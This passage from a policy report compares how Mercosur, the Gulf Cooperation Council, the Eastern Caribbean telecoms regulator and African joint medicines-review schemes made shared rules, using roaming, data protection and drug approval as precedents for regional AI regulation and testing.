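The trade agreement with the European Union shows that the parliaments can move fast. Brazil's Congress approved it on 17 March 2026, two months after the signing (Senado Federal, 2026), and by 10 April all four Mercosur governments had notified the EU that their procedures were complete (Council of the EU, *Notificación relativa a la aplicación provisional del Acuerdo Interino de Comercio*, 2026). It has applied since 1 May, after 26 years of negotiations (The Rio Times, *World's Largest Trade Zone Activates Friday*,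 2026). By contrast, Brazil's Congress approved Mercosur's trade facilitation agreement in September 2023, but the president's decree came only in May 2026 (Aduana News, *Brazil incorporates the MERCOSUR trade facilitation agreement into its domestic law*, 2026). Much of the delay therefore seems to come from low priority rather than the procedure itself. An AI rule would need at least one powerful government, and probably some exporters, to care about it.

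### The agreement to end roaming charges

The four foreign ministers signed the roaming agreement in Santa Fe, Argentina, on 17 July 2019. It requires mobile operators to charge customers who travel to another member the same prices as at home, under their existing plan. It covers mobile data as well as calls, whereas the East African cap covered only calls.

The agreement needed only two ratifications to come into force, so one slow parliament could not block it. It also set up a committee of diplomats and telecoms regulators from the countries that had ratified, to choose when operators must start. National regulators then supervise the operators, and disputes between governments go to Mercosur's ordinary dispute system.

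The operators were involved from early on. La Mañana, a Uruguayan newspaper, described a meeting in Asunción where companies and regulators from the four countries worked on the details. Claro attended for three of the countries and Telefónica for two, so part of the work was internal to the companies, as it had been for MTN and Airtel in East Africa.

Argentina's Congress approved the roaming agreement in 2024, almost five years after it was signed, according to El Cronista's *El Gobierno aprobó un acuerdo para eliminar el cobro del roaming*. That December, the Argentine regulator announced that free roaming would start on 29 December, then withdrew the announcement within hours. Officials said they still had to settle technical matters with Uruguay and Paraguay and that Brazil had not finished ratifying, La Voz de San Justo reported in *Se postergó la implementación de roaming gratuito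 en países del Mercosur*.

Brazil was the slowest to ratify the agreement. The bill to approve it dates from 2022 but reached the Senate only in February 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Decreto Legislativo n° 159, de 2022*. Congress completed its approval on 2 September 2025. The government deposited its ratification on 22 October, the agreement took effect for Brazil on 21 November, and President Lula promulgated it on 18 December.

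On the day Congress finished, Brazilian officials told Mercosur's Digital Agenda Group, the forum for digital policy, that the agreement would start 90 days after promulgation. The group's minutes, MERCOSUR's *XXXIV Reunião Ordinária do Grupo de Agenda Digital do MERCOSUL* (2025), record this estimate, which implied a start in mid-March 2026. But the agreement leaves the date to the committee, and the Brazilian decree does not set one either. The committee does not appear to have announced a date since, so travellers are probably still paying whatever their own plans charge. Some operators choose to include neighbouring countries in their plans.

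By October 2025 the two-ratification clause had not yet put the agreement into practice. Uruguay, Paraguay and Argentina had all ratified it and could legally have applied it among themselves, but they were still preparing the documents that operators would need, according to MERCOSUR's *LXVI Reunião Ordinária da Comissão Temática de Serviços Públicos de Telecomunicações* (2025). The four delegations agreed to build on existing agreements with Chile, an associate but not a full member of Mercosur.

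Those bilateral agreements have worked. Argentina and Chile ended roaming charges between them in 2020, and Brazil and Chile did so in July 2023, under their separate trade agreements. The Rio Times reported that Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, set up a working group and adapted its operating manual to carry out the Chilean deal. A Brazilian can therefore pay home prices in Santiago but has no such guarantee in Montevideo. In West and East Africa, pairs of willing governments also reached roaming deals before their blocs did. Two Mercosur governments that wanted to exchange reports of AI failures would probably do best to sign a short agreement of their own and invite the others later.

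### Data protection and the pull of Europe

Mercosur has no binding common law on data protection. The older members have nonetheless ended up with broadly similar national laws.

| Country | General data protection law | EU adequacy decision |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 2000 | 2003 |
| Uruguay | 2008 | 2012 |
| Brazil | 2018 | 2026 |
| Paraguay | 2025, after a 2020 law on credit data | None |
| Bolivia | None | None |

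Adequacy decisions, which make it easier to receive personal data from the EU, matter to call centres, software firms and banks with European clients. Argentina and Uruguay based their data protection laws on European rules and soon obtained adequacy decisions, which the European Commission confirmed in January 2024. Brazil modelled its law on the GDPR, and in early 2026 it and the EU recognised each other's rules. Argentina and Uruguay have also joined the Council of Europe's data protection convention. In each case the government was responding to something Europe offered, and Mercosur never offered a similar reward.

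Paraguay's position is less settled. It appears to have enacted its general data protection law in November 2025, but in March 2026 a Paraguayan senator still described such legislation as work in progress, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *4th Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026). Paraguay probably still lacks detailed rules and a working authority.

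Laws that share a European origin still allow very different fines. Brazil's authority can fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais (about $9 million) per breach. Uruguay's maximum is around $80,000. Argentina's statute set a maximum of 100,000 pesos per breach in 2000, when a peso was worth a dollar. Inflation has since reduced that to less than $100, although the regulator can add together fines for several breaches. Bills to replace the Argentine law have failed in Congress.

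Adequacy with Europe also does little to ease data trade between neighbours. Brazil gave its first adequacy recognition to the EU rather than to Argentina or Uruguay, so a firm in São Paulo may find it easier to send customer records to Lisbon than to Buenos Aires.

In 2025, while Brazil held Mercosur's rotating presidency, it tried to fill part of this gap with a draft recommendation on cooperation between the national data protection authorities. In August the Digital Agenda Group passed the draft to a specialist commission on personal data, according to MERCOSUR's *XXXIII Reunião Ordinária do Grupo de Agenda Digital do MERCOSUL* (2025). The commission met on 29 August. Four days later Argentina asked each country's lawyers to check the text before it went to the Common Market Group, because a recommendation on cybersecurity had run into formal problems there. Uruguay agreed, and so did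 Paraguay, provided that the group approved the text before the end of the year. The delegations gave themselves two weeks to comment on the text's form and wording.

The Common Market Group does not appear to have adopted the text since. Argentina's request was reasonable, and no delegation objected to the idea. But the draft would have imposed no obligations, and authorities that want to work together on a case can write to each other without it. It still had to pass through a commission, the Digital Agenda Group, lawyers from four countries and the Common Market Group.

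Mercosur does approve some non-binding texts. Recommendations on submarine cables and on newer internet addressing were still with the Common Market Group in mid-June 2025, and ministers approved them within weeks. Both covered technical subjects on which the telecoms regulators already agreed.

### The AI texts

Mercosur's human rights ministers and senior officials adopted a declaration of principles on AI and human rights in 2023. The same year, the presidents issued a declaration on democracy and the integrity of information online. These declarations express a shared position that diplomats can use in negotiations elsewhere. Member states do not incorporate them into national law, so they give national courts and regulators no rules to apply.

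The most detailed text is Recommendation 03/2026, which the Mercosur Parliament sent to the Common Market Council on 27 April 2026. Parlamento del MERCOSUR's *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives members basic guidelines for writing their own AI laws. Its ten principles, including human oversight, transparency, security and non-discrimination, follow the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021. It also recommends that governments retrain workers whose jobs AI threatens, and it reserves final decisions on diagnosis and treatment for humans.

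Two provisions would matter for advanced AI. The recitals argue that self-regulation by AI developers has proved insufficient and that developers admit this, and the text therefore expects developers as well as governments to monitor AI systems throughout their life. However, it does not require companies to report incidents, give a regulator access to a model or submit to tests, and it sets no penalties. It defines AI as technology that lets machines do tasks requiring human intelligence, which would cover a chess program as well as a frontier model, and it has no separate rules for the most capable systems.

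Article 5 is unclear about who would enforce the rules. It first provides for an authority to supervise and regulate the use of AI in Mercosur. The next paragraph leaves each member to define the competent authority according to its own constitution and institutions, and gives this authority the power to issue rules and guidelines. The most likely reading is one national authority per member, since members could not each define a single regional regulator. The text does not specify how these authorities would cooperate. It mentions no budget or staff, and members "could consider" setting up ethics commissions or observatories.

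A recommendation from the Mercosur Parliament does not bind the Council. The Parliament chose this weaker instrument over a draft rule, which would have required the Council to report every six months on what it had done with the draft. The Council could reissue the text as its own recommendation, but that would not be binding either. To make it law, ministers would have to adopt it as a decision by consensus, and each member would then have to incorporate it into national law.

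The recommendation could still be useful to a legislator in Asunción or La Paz who needs a starting point. But that legislator could also start from the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament's model law on AI, which the recommendation cites, or from Brazil's much more developed bill.

### Brazil's bill and Argentina's deregulation

Brazil has about three quarters of Mercosur's people and more than 70% of its output. The Brazilian Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by early 2026, and it does not appear to have become law since.

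The Senate's version sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. It would ban a few uses and impose duties such as impact assessments on high-risk ones, including tools that select job applicants or help diagnose patients. Developers of general-purpose models would have to assess the risks of those models, and would have further duties if the models posed a systemic risk. The bill would also make developers pay for copyrighted material they use in training.

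Brazil's data protection authority, which in 2024 ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, would coordinate the sector regulators. The maximum fine would be 50 million reais or 2% of Brazilian turnover, well below the European maximum. The authorities could also suspend a system, which would probably worry a large provider more than a fine.

Argentina, by contrast, is deregulating. President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, created a ministry for deregulation and has courted AI companies with a promise that the state will not interfere. His government has also signed a trade agreement with the United States that covers digital trade. Argentina is unlikely to accept a Mercosur rule modelled on Brazil's bill, and because Mercosur decides by consensus, its refusal alone would block one.

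Argentina also wants a smaller and cheaper Mercosur. In 2025 it proposed merging the bloc's social policy institute with its human rights institute, which would be well suited to work on AI and rights. The other members preferred to keep both. A new regional AI authority would need the consent of a government that is trying to reduce the number of regional bodies. Relations among the presidents are not close either. They ended their December 2025 summit without a joint communiqué, although members agreed on a 41-point declaration, according to MercoPress' *Paraguay handed over Mercosur pro-tempore presidency* (2025).

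This leaves room for narrow rules. In 2026 the Common Market Group adopted Resolution 31/26, which aims to make online shopping more transparent and secure (Carmini, *Argentina*, 2026). The older members already have national consumer protection authorities, and consumer protection is less divisive than AI. A similar resolution might require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, though every member would still have to incorporate it.

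Brazil may have more influence outside the formal process. If its bill passes, foreign providers will have to prepare documents and safeguards for Brazil, and some may find it simpler to offer the same product across the region. Argentina cannot veto that choice. But providers would have no obligations to a regulator in Paraguay, and they could withhold the safeguards wherever the law did not require them.

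### What Paraguay and Bolivia could gain

Mercosur can probably help its two lowest-capacity members most by giving them access to Brazilian expertise. Brazil already plays something like Singapore's role in ASEAN. Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, wrote a cybersecurity guide for telecoms companies, and the four delegations removed its references to Brazilian regulations so that the other members could adopt it. In October 2025 Anatel showed foreign officials how it certifies equipment and gave them a tour of its laboratory for fighting television piracy. Paraguay's regulator could learn to assess AI systems in the same way, without waiting for a common law.

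Mercosur also has a better way of sharing costs than the East African Community. Brazil contributes 70% of the money for its Structural Convergence Fund (FOCEM), Argentina 27%, Uruguay 2% and Paraguay 1%, and the fund spends most of it in the smaller members. If members paid for a testing centre on the American scale, at $10 million a year, in these proportions, Brazil would pay $7 million a year and Paraguay $100,000. FOCEM has already supported a joint project in health research and biotechnology across several members, a reasonable precedent for a shared laboratory. However, members have not settled the fund's future, and Brazil and Argentina would have to agree to keep paying.

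Bolivia would gain more than Paraguay because it is starting from further behind. It became a full member in 2024 and has four years to adopt the bloc's rules. In June 2025 it was still working out which of its obligations to the Andean Community, a neighbouring trade bloc it also belongs to, affected its Mercosur commitments. It has asked to join the next phase of FOCEM but has been largely absent from the digital work. Only the four older members attended the Digital Agenda Group's meetings in August and September 2025, and in August Brazil stressed that it was important for Bolivia to take part.

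## Gulf Cooperation Council: wealth and computing power without a common regulator

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is the only one of the five blocs in which no government would struggle to pay for an AI testing laboratory. Split equally, a centre on the American scale would cost each of its six members about $1.7 million a year. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia urges GCC to integrate digital networks, computing power* (2026), investors have put more than $14.9 billion into Saudi Arabia's digital infrastructure alone, and the kingdom's data centre capacity is projected to reach 467 megawatts in 2026, up from 68 in 2021. Yet the GCC has no AI regulator and no binding AI law. Its members can regulate together when they want to, since they agreed on price caps for roaming and applied them fairly quickly.

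### How the Council makes law

The six heads of state form the Supreme Council, which usually meets every December. Substantive decisions need the agreement of every member taking part, while procedural ones need only a majority, according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Two thirds of the members make a quorum, so a ruler cannot formally block a decision by staying away, unlike in Mercosur, where every member must be present. But the others would gain little from adopting a rule that the absent state could ignore.

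The Council produces two kinds of common law. Members undertake to bring a binding "unified law" into force through their own decrees, but they can use a guiding law as a model, copy parts of it or ignore it. Oman Observer's *GCC initiates steps for a joint action on economic reforms* reports that members extended a common law on fisheries only "on a guiding basis", until the end of 2025. It also reports that ministers agreed on a consumer protection law and planned regulations to implement it. This suggests that the law is binding, since a model text would hardly need such regulations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *GCC Launches Platform for Unified Review of Gulf Legislation* (2026) reports that the Secretariat opened an online platform in June 2026 where lawyers can look up the Council's unified legislation.

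Even formal agreements do not guarantee action. The members agreed on a common framework for value-added tax in 2016, but only four of the six have introduced the tax, at rates from 5% to 15%. They launched a customs union in 2003, and in December 2025 the leaders were still telling ministers to complete its remaining requirements, according to the GCC General Secretariat (2025).

Nobody can force a government that falls behind on the Council's decisions to catch up. The Secretariat in Riyadh monitors whether members carry them out but cannot penalise a member that doesn't. The leaders form the Council's Dispute Settlement Commission separately for each dispute, and it deals with governments. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar in 2017, and the rulers ended the rift themselves at a summit three and a half years later. A Kuwaiti customer harmed by an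 AI product has no Gulf court in which to sue the developer, and no regional office can inspect or fine a technology company.

### The roaming caps

The Gulf telecoms regulators dealt with roaming in two rounds. In 2010 they set common ceilings for outgoing calls, one on what operators could charge each other and one on what they could charge travelling customers. The ceilings were expressed in Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, so no member's currency served as the reference. National regulators then ordered their licensed operators to comply. Oman's regulator, the TRA, converted the retail ceilings into Omani rials and directed operators to apply them. The regulation dates from June 2010 and took full effect in February 2012, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

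That left text messages, received calls and mobile data. The Council's Roaming Working Group found that roaming rates bore little relation to cost and was particularly concerned about data prices. It proposed capping all services from January 2016, according to *Industry Updates*, published by SAMENA Council, a regional telecoms industry association. In 2015 the Gulf states agreed to reduce charges in steps, over three years for calls and texts and five years for data.

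The best price figures come from the UAE. TradeArabia's *UAE TRA directs 42pc cut in GCC roaming rates* (2016) reported that the regulator had ordered operators to cut Gulf roaming rates by an average of 42% from April 2016. A year later, Zawya's *Roaming rates in GCC slashed for UAE mobile subscribers* (2017) reported a further average fall of 18%. If both averages cover the same services, prices fell by slightly more than half. In the second round, data prices fell most, by 35%, against 19% for received calls and 13% for texts, according to TradeArabia's *TRA asks UAE mobile operators cut GCC roaming rates*. These figures come from the regulator, which had an interest in reporting good news.

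The ceilings were generous to operators. In Oman, *TRA's directive regarding wholesale and retail caps of IMR across the GCC* sets out a reduction in the data cap from 0.500 rial per megabyte to 0.161 over five steps. That is a cut of two thirds, but a gigabyte at the final rate would still cost about $420. Operators could charge less, and in Qatar some call prices were already below the ceiling in 2015. The caps probably helped travellers without a roaming package most.

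The effect of the caps on traffic is unknown, because the Gulf regulators do not appear to have published any figures. Sutherland (2011), in *International mobile roaming in the Arab states*, criticised them early on for not quantifying the likely benefits. Sutherland also thought they had missed a chance to build on the Kuwaiti mobile group Zain's decision to abolish roaming surcharges.

Even so, the first round took 20 months from regulation to full effect, while ECOWAS was still reviewing its roaming regulation after eight years. As in East Africa, the telecoms regulators already existed and a few groups, here Zain, Saudi Arabia's stc and Qatar's Ooredoo, ran networks in several countries. Gulf governments also own large stakes in most of the main operators.

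### Six approaches to privacy

The Gulf states never agreed on a binding privacy law.

| Country | General data protection law | Usual maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 2016 | 5 million riyals (about $1.4 million) |
| Bahrain | 2018 | 20,000 dinars (about $53,000) |
| Saudi Arabia | 2021, amended in 2023 | 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), doubled for repeat breaches |
| UAE | 2021 | The law leaves the amounts to the cabinet |
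| Oman | 2022 | 500,000 rials (about $1.3 million) |
| Kuwait | None, only rules from the telecoms regulator | No general fine |

Data protection rules differ even within the UAE, because the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, where many foreign firms have offices, wrote their own.

Oman Observer lists a personal data privacy framework among the Council's recent joint measures. The framework is guidance, and it appears to be newer than all five national laws, so it could not have shaped them. To follow it closely, governments would have to amend laws they have only just begun to enforce.

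ECOWAS adopted a binding act with far less money, so poverty does not explain why the Gulf Cooperation Council has none. The typical Gulf state has its own law and regulator. Each member could afford to act alone, which may be part of the reason they did.

### The ethics manual and the AI strategy

The Council's digital government committees, which mainly deal with public services, handle its work on AI. In June 2021 ministers approved a team on AI and emerging technologies, according to a speech published by the GCC General Secretariat (2025). The team has produced three texts. The best known is the Guiding Manual on the Ethics of AI Use, which Bahrain proposed in 2023 and ministers reviewed in Muscat, according to Oman Observer's *GCC ministerial committee meeting discusses AI ethics*. The other two are frameworks, one for using AI in public services and one for using it in climate forecasting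 and disaster management. Oman proposed both, according to MEA Tech Watch's *GCC eGovernment Executive Committee Advances Regional Digital Transformation at 27th Meeting* (2025).

The manual's principles include human autonomy, safety and reliability, non-discrimination, privacy and data security. Unlike the ASEAN guides, they also include respect for Islamic principles and the national identity of the Gulf states. The manual is voluntary, like those guides, and gives no regulator the right to see a provider's test results.

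Bahrain adopted the manual in July 2025, together with a national policy on the use of AI, according to GulfBase (2025). The policy is mainly for officials who build or run digital services, and it directs them to follow the manual and Bahrain's laws on personal data and state documents. Bahrain itself therefore sets all the binding duties in this package. The manual can still save a small administration some work, since Bahrain, with about 1.6 million people, did not have to draft the ethical part alone.

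The unified AI strategy has moved more slowly. The Council's digital government officials approved the idea in Kuwait in May 2025 and asked Bahrain to lead the drafting, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit*. The Emirati account, Zawya's *UAE participates in the 27th meeting of the Executive Committee*, calls the planned text a "Gulf Guiding Strategy", so it was not going to be binding. In October 2025 the Council's secretary general, Jasem Albudaiwi, told a forum in Abu Dhabi that work on the strategy was under way and listed the lack of unified legislative standards among the remaining challenges.

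Bahrain then took over the Council's presidency for 2026, which should have helped. But iGA's *Kingdom of Bahrain Chairs the 28th Meeting of the GCC Digital Government* (2026) lists a digital government award and a workshop on UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation among the topics of the officials' meeting in May, and does not mention the strategy. Neither does Gulf Times' *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government* (2026), which covers the ministers' meeting in Bahrain on 29 October.

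Ministers may have finished the AI strategy. Tariq Al Hassan, the Bahraini police chief who chaired the October meeting, welcomed the approval of the ethics manual and of a Gulf guiding strategy, according to Akhbar Al-Khaleej's *خلال ترؤسه الاجتماع العاشر للجنة الوزارية للحكومة الرقمية بدول مجلس التعاون* (2026). He may have meant the AI strategy, but Bahrain also led the drafting of an e-government guidance strategy for 2024 to 2030, which ministers discussed in 2024, according to iGA. The Council does not appear to have published an AI strategy, so the strategy's status in late 2026 is unclear.

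The rulers have taken up AI legislation only briefly. They asked their Advisory Commission, a body of experts from each member state, to study unified policies and laws on the use of AI. At the December 2025 summit they "reviewed" its views on AI and on natural disasters, and announced no decision.

### Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and the competition for AI

Saudi Arabia and the UAE want the same investors, data centres and corporate headquarters. The GCC General Secretariat (2026) projects that AI will add $260 billion a year to the Gulf economies by 2030. Both countries also want to host computing for others. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) describes the Gulf states as partners in the infrastructure behind American AI, and AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* presents them as a practical source of extra capacity for Europe.

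The Gulf's advanced chips come from American companies under American export licences, and each government negotiates for its own national AI company. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips to Abu Dhabi's G42 and the same number to Saudi Arabia's Humain. Neither government has much reason to let a regional office set conditions on how it uses the chips when the other government has a vote in that office.

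The Gulf states compete with one another partly through their laws. Since 2024 Saudi Arabia has generally refused government contracts to foreign companies whose regional headquarters are elsewhere, often in Dubai. In 2025 it consulted on a law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under another country's rules. The UAE competes through its free zones. A common AI law would take away some of the states' freedom to set their own rules, and a strict one might send investors outside the bloc. Gulf state funds also own stakes in model providers, including Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign fund in Anthropic.

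Both countries are meanwhile building national bodies that would have to give up powers to a regional one. In June 2026 the UAE approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which will absorb the office that oversees its privacy law, according to Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority*. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority already both supervises privacy and promotes AI. Officials with both duties may not welcome a neighbouring country checking their privacy supervision.

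Rivalry has blocked a common Gulf institution before. The Gulf states planned a single currency, but the UAE withdrew in 2009 after the others chose Riyadh over Abu Dhabi for the central bank. Oman had already left. According to the Middle East Institute, Oman and Qatar have long worried that Saudi plans for integration would reduce their autonomy. Relations between Saudi Arabia and the UAE worsened again in December 2025, when a separatist group backed by the UAE seized territory in Yemen and Saudi Arabia responded with airstrikes. The two countries then feuded publicly over Yemen, Sudan and Libya.

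### Evidence that rivalry is not decisive

The most direct counter-evidence is a Saudi proposal made after that feud began. On 18 October 2026 the Saudi communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, urged the Gulf telecoms ministers to create a shared digital network and pool their computing resources. He had called AI a "golden opportunity" for Gulf integration the year before, according to Saudi MCIT's *Communications Minister Stresses Importance of Gulf Integration in Technology, AI* (2025). But the proposal is an industrial plan in which Saudi Arabia would be a large supplier, and it sets no rules for the companies that use the shared computers. The ministers do not appear to have adopted it.

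At the December 2025 summit, the leaders approved a common Civil Aviation Authority with its headquarters in the UAE, so Saudi Arabia accepted for aviation the kind of arrangement that the UAE had refused for the central bank. They also approved an agreement on the Gulf railway, and in November 2026, months after the Yemen rupture, Akhbar Al-Khaleej reported that members had signed it. These governments could probably set up a common AI body too, if they saw the same practical need. Aircraft and trains need compatible rules to cross borders, whereas a chatbot works in Doha whether or not Oman has approved it.

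Cybersecurity is the area of GCC cooperation closest to AI, and the Council has done more there than issue declarations. The GCC General Secretariat lists an executive plan for its 2024–2028 cybersecurity strategy, rules for sharing information on a common threat platform, and annual joint drills. Iranian strikes on data centres and internet lines during the 2026 war gave members another reason to cooperate. Members could also use the threat platform to exchange reports of serious AI failures.

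Saudi Arabia also promotes digital cooperation through the Digital Cooperation Organization, a wider body it launched in Riyadh in 2020. The organisation and the Council signed a programme to 2026 that covers AI ethics, cross-border data policy and aligning legislation, according to The Daily Tribune's *DCO and GCC Strengthen Regional Digital Cooperation with New Executive Program*. But the UAE was not among the organisation's 16 member states in 2025, so common rules agreed there would have left out one of the two countries that matter most.

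Explanations for the lack of a common Gulf regulator may also overstate the role of rivalry. Mercosur and ASEAN have no binding AI law either, and the Gulf's two largest economies can hire specialists and negotiate with providers without their neighbours' help. Bahrain, Oman and Kuwait have more to gain from a shared laboratory, which probably helps explain why Bahrain and Oman proposed all three of the Council's AI texts.

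## Sharing expertise: telecoms, medicines and AI testing

Some small states have shared experts for more than twenty years. Five Caribbean states share the specialists who advise them on telecoms, and medicines regulators in East and southern Africa review drug applications together. The joint work has mostly gone well, and much of the delay has come afterwards, when each government had to act on it. A shared AI testing team would probably cost about a third as much as separate national teams. But model providers, unlike drug companies, usually do not need a regulator's approval to sell their products, so they have less reason to cooperate.

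### The Eastern Caribbean telecoms regulator

Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines have about half a million people between them. In May 2000, when Cable & Wireless still dominated telecoms in the islands, their governments signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL). They wanted to build up service industries, which needed cheaper and better communications. ITU's *The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Regulatory Authority* describes how a review of the sector grew into a $10.2 million reform project funded by the World Bank. That is about $2 million per country, and most of these governments could hardly have paid for it alone.

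ECTEL consists of a Council of Ministers, a regional Directorate and a national commission in each member state, according to the World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)*. The Directorate in Saint Lucia employs engineers, economists and lawyers shared by the member states. They plan radio frequency use, assess licence applications, draft regulations and work out price controls. The national commissions receive applications, handle complaints and check that operators keep to their licences. Ministers make the final decisions. The Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority Treaty Act* (2021), for example, defines a frequency authorisation as one that the minister grants.

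In 2015 ECTEL's Directorate drafted an outline of new service quality rules and recommended that the national commissions consult on it. The Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation* includes replies from Dominica's commission and from LIME, the Cable & Wireless brand. Because one team did the drafting, officials in Dominica only had to comment.

Operators' fees, especially for radio frequencies, pay for most of this work. ECTEL therefore depends much less on its members' finance ministries than the East African Community does. Funding for the national commissions was less clear, and ECTEL (2016) listed settling it among the aims of a new law.

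Prices of international calls fell sharply after Digicel and other competitors entered the islands' markets in the early 2000s. ECTEL probably contributed, because a company can refuse one small island more easily than five acting together. But prices also fell in Jamaica and Barbados, which opened their markets at about the same time with national regulators, so competition was probably the main cause. Independent evaluations are scarce, and ECTEL wrote much of the published record.

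The shared staff could not make up for gaps in the law. Cable & Wireless bought its main broadband rival, Columbus, in 2015, and ECTEL acknowledged a year later that the existing legislation did not cover mergers. The bill meant to fill this gap had to pass five parliaments. ECTEL was still consulting on it in 2016, and at a later meeting in Dominica ministers were promising a "new and robust regulatory framework", according to Caribbean Times' *Dominica ministerial meeting affected by inadequate regional transportation*.

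The original law had passed much faster. Digital Watch's *The Treaty establishing Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* explains that each state had to enact the treaty separately. Grenada passed its telecommunications act the same year the treaty was signed. World Bank money and the prospect of ending a monopoly gave governments a reason to hurry. Antigua and Barbuda, whose government owns a telecoms operator, stayed out, and ICT Pulse thought it unlikely to join in the foreseeable future.

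### Joint medicines review in East Africa

Medicines are a closer precedent for AI testing, because specialists have to judge a complicated product that is usually made abroad. A company that wants to sell a drug sends the regulator evidence on the drug's quality, safety and effects, which reviewers may take months to check. When the East African Community began its joint programme in 2012, only Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had semi-independent medicines agencies. Burundi, Rwanda and Zanzibar (which regulates medicines separately from mainland Tanzania) relied on departments or boards in their health ministries.

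*Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* (Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for reviewing medicines jointly. A company sends its file to Tanzania's agency, which checks that it is complete. Two national agencies review it, and Uganda's leads any factory inspection. Experts from all seven agencies then meet to discuss the reviews, and the company receives one list of questions instead of seven. If the experts are satisfied, the Community's Secretariat issues a recommendation, which should take 300 days. The company then applies and pays a fee in each country where it wants to sell, and that country's agency decides.

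The first joint review, in 2015, covered two Roche cancer medicines that no East African country had registered. Tanzania registered them within four months instead of the usual two years (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020, *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*). Kenya and Uganda followed, and Roche did not apply elsewhere in the region.

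In about ten years, the agencies held 25 joint sessions, reviewed about 202 products and recommended 107, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. This is a small share of the region's work, since Kenya alone received 909 applications in 2021. The common file format had a much wider effect. Companies used it for more than 3,500 ordinary national applications between 2015 and 2017, compared with 49 joint ones.

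Mashingia and colleagues' 2020 article reports that national review times also fell, from about 24 months in 2012 to 8 to 14 months in Kenya and 10 to 12 in Tanzania by 2017. The 2012 figure is an estimate based partly on what past applicants remembered. Training and the common format probably explain more of the improvement than the joint sessions, which few products went through.

Joint review times are less consistent. Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, report that the median fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. But Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure*, found medians of 933 days for products approved in 2018, 274 in 2020 and 606 in 2021. The 2018 figure is high partly because 11 of that year's 19 products had been waiting since early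 2016. Up to 2019, companies' replies to questions took 170 of the median 372 days.

### The delay at the national step

After a joint recommendation, national agencies must still approve a product before a company can sell it. They are supposed to do so within 116 days, but none of the five agencies with usable data came close. The table compares each agency's median approval time after a joint recommendation with its average time for an ordinary generic (a copy of an existing medicine) that it reviewed by itself.

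| Agency | Reviewers | Days from joint recommendation to national approval, 2018–2021 | Days for its own full review of a generic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 55 | 515 | 93 |
| Uganda | 30 | 582 | 261 |
| Rwanda | 15 | 649 | 270 |
| Kenya | 28 | 683 | 739 |
| Burundi | 3 | 965 | Not available |

The last column comes from *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines* (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024), and the others from Mashingia and colleagues (2023). The two measures of time are not strictly comparable, because the first includes any time a company took to apply and pay its fees. Even so, a company that only wanted to sell in Tanzania would have done much better to apply there directly. Many companies came to the same conclusion, according to *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (Miletic, Adam and colleagues, 2023).

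Some national agencies sent the recommended product through their own scientific committee before approving it. Others lacked the evidence they needed to do so. One official told Ngum and colleagues that agencies received a list of approved products "without the report", which they needed for national registration. Staff often saw joint reviews as extra work. By 2019 no more than five of the seven agencies had registered any one product, partly because companies chose not to apply in small markets.

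The situation seems to have improved since. Niyibizi and colleagues report that the national step took a median of seven months, against a target of three. A continental pilot that ran until October 2025 was even faster. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* reports that its products became available in four African regions in under three months, and that some countries approved them within two weeks of the joint listing. But the pilot covered a few innovative products, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) paid for the assessment of ten of them, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. National regulators may not move as fast on routine recommendations.

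### Southern Africa's cheaper scheme

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a similar scheme, ZaZiBoNa, in 2013. A company applies to at least two participating countries and pays their fees at the start. One country reviews the file, a second checks the review, and the World Health Organization (WHO) checks the quality of both reports. Assessors from the participating countries then meet and give a non-binding opinion.

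*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) found that ZaZiBoNa had considered 289 products by October 2019. Of the 203 it had finished assessing, 56% received a positive opinion and 20% a negative one, and companies withdrew the rest. The median time to an opinion was nine months in most years and 18 months in 2018. These medians exclude the time countries took before and after the joint review. According to Niyibizi and colleagues, participating countries later registered 152 of 235 jointly assessed products, or 65%.

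The scheme has been cheap to run. Countries take turns hosting and paying for the quarterly meetings. Niyibizi and colleagues cite a cost of $2,768 per joint recommendation, which looks too low to include the assessors' full salaries. By contrast, donors gave almost $25 million for medicines harmonisation in East Africa between 2012 and 2017, and $9 million of it went directly to the Community's activities. That is about $180,000 for each joint application, though it also paid for training, computer systems and stronger national agencies. Member governments were supposed to take over the funding but contributed little.

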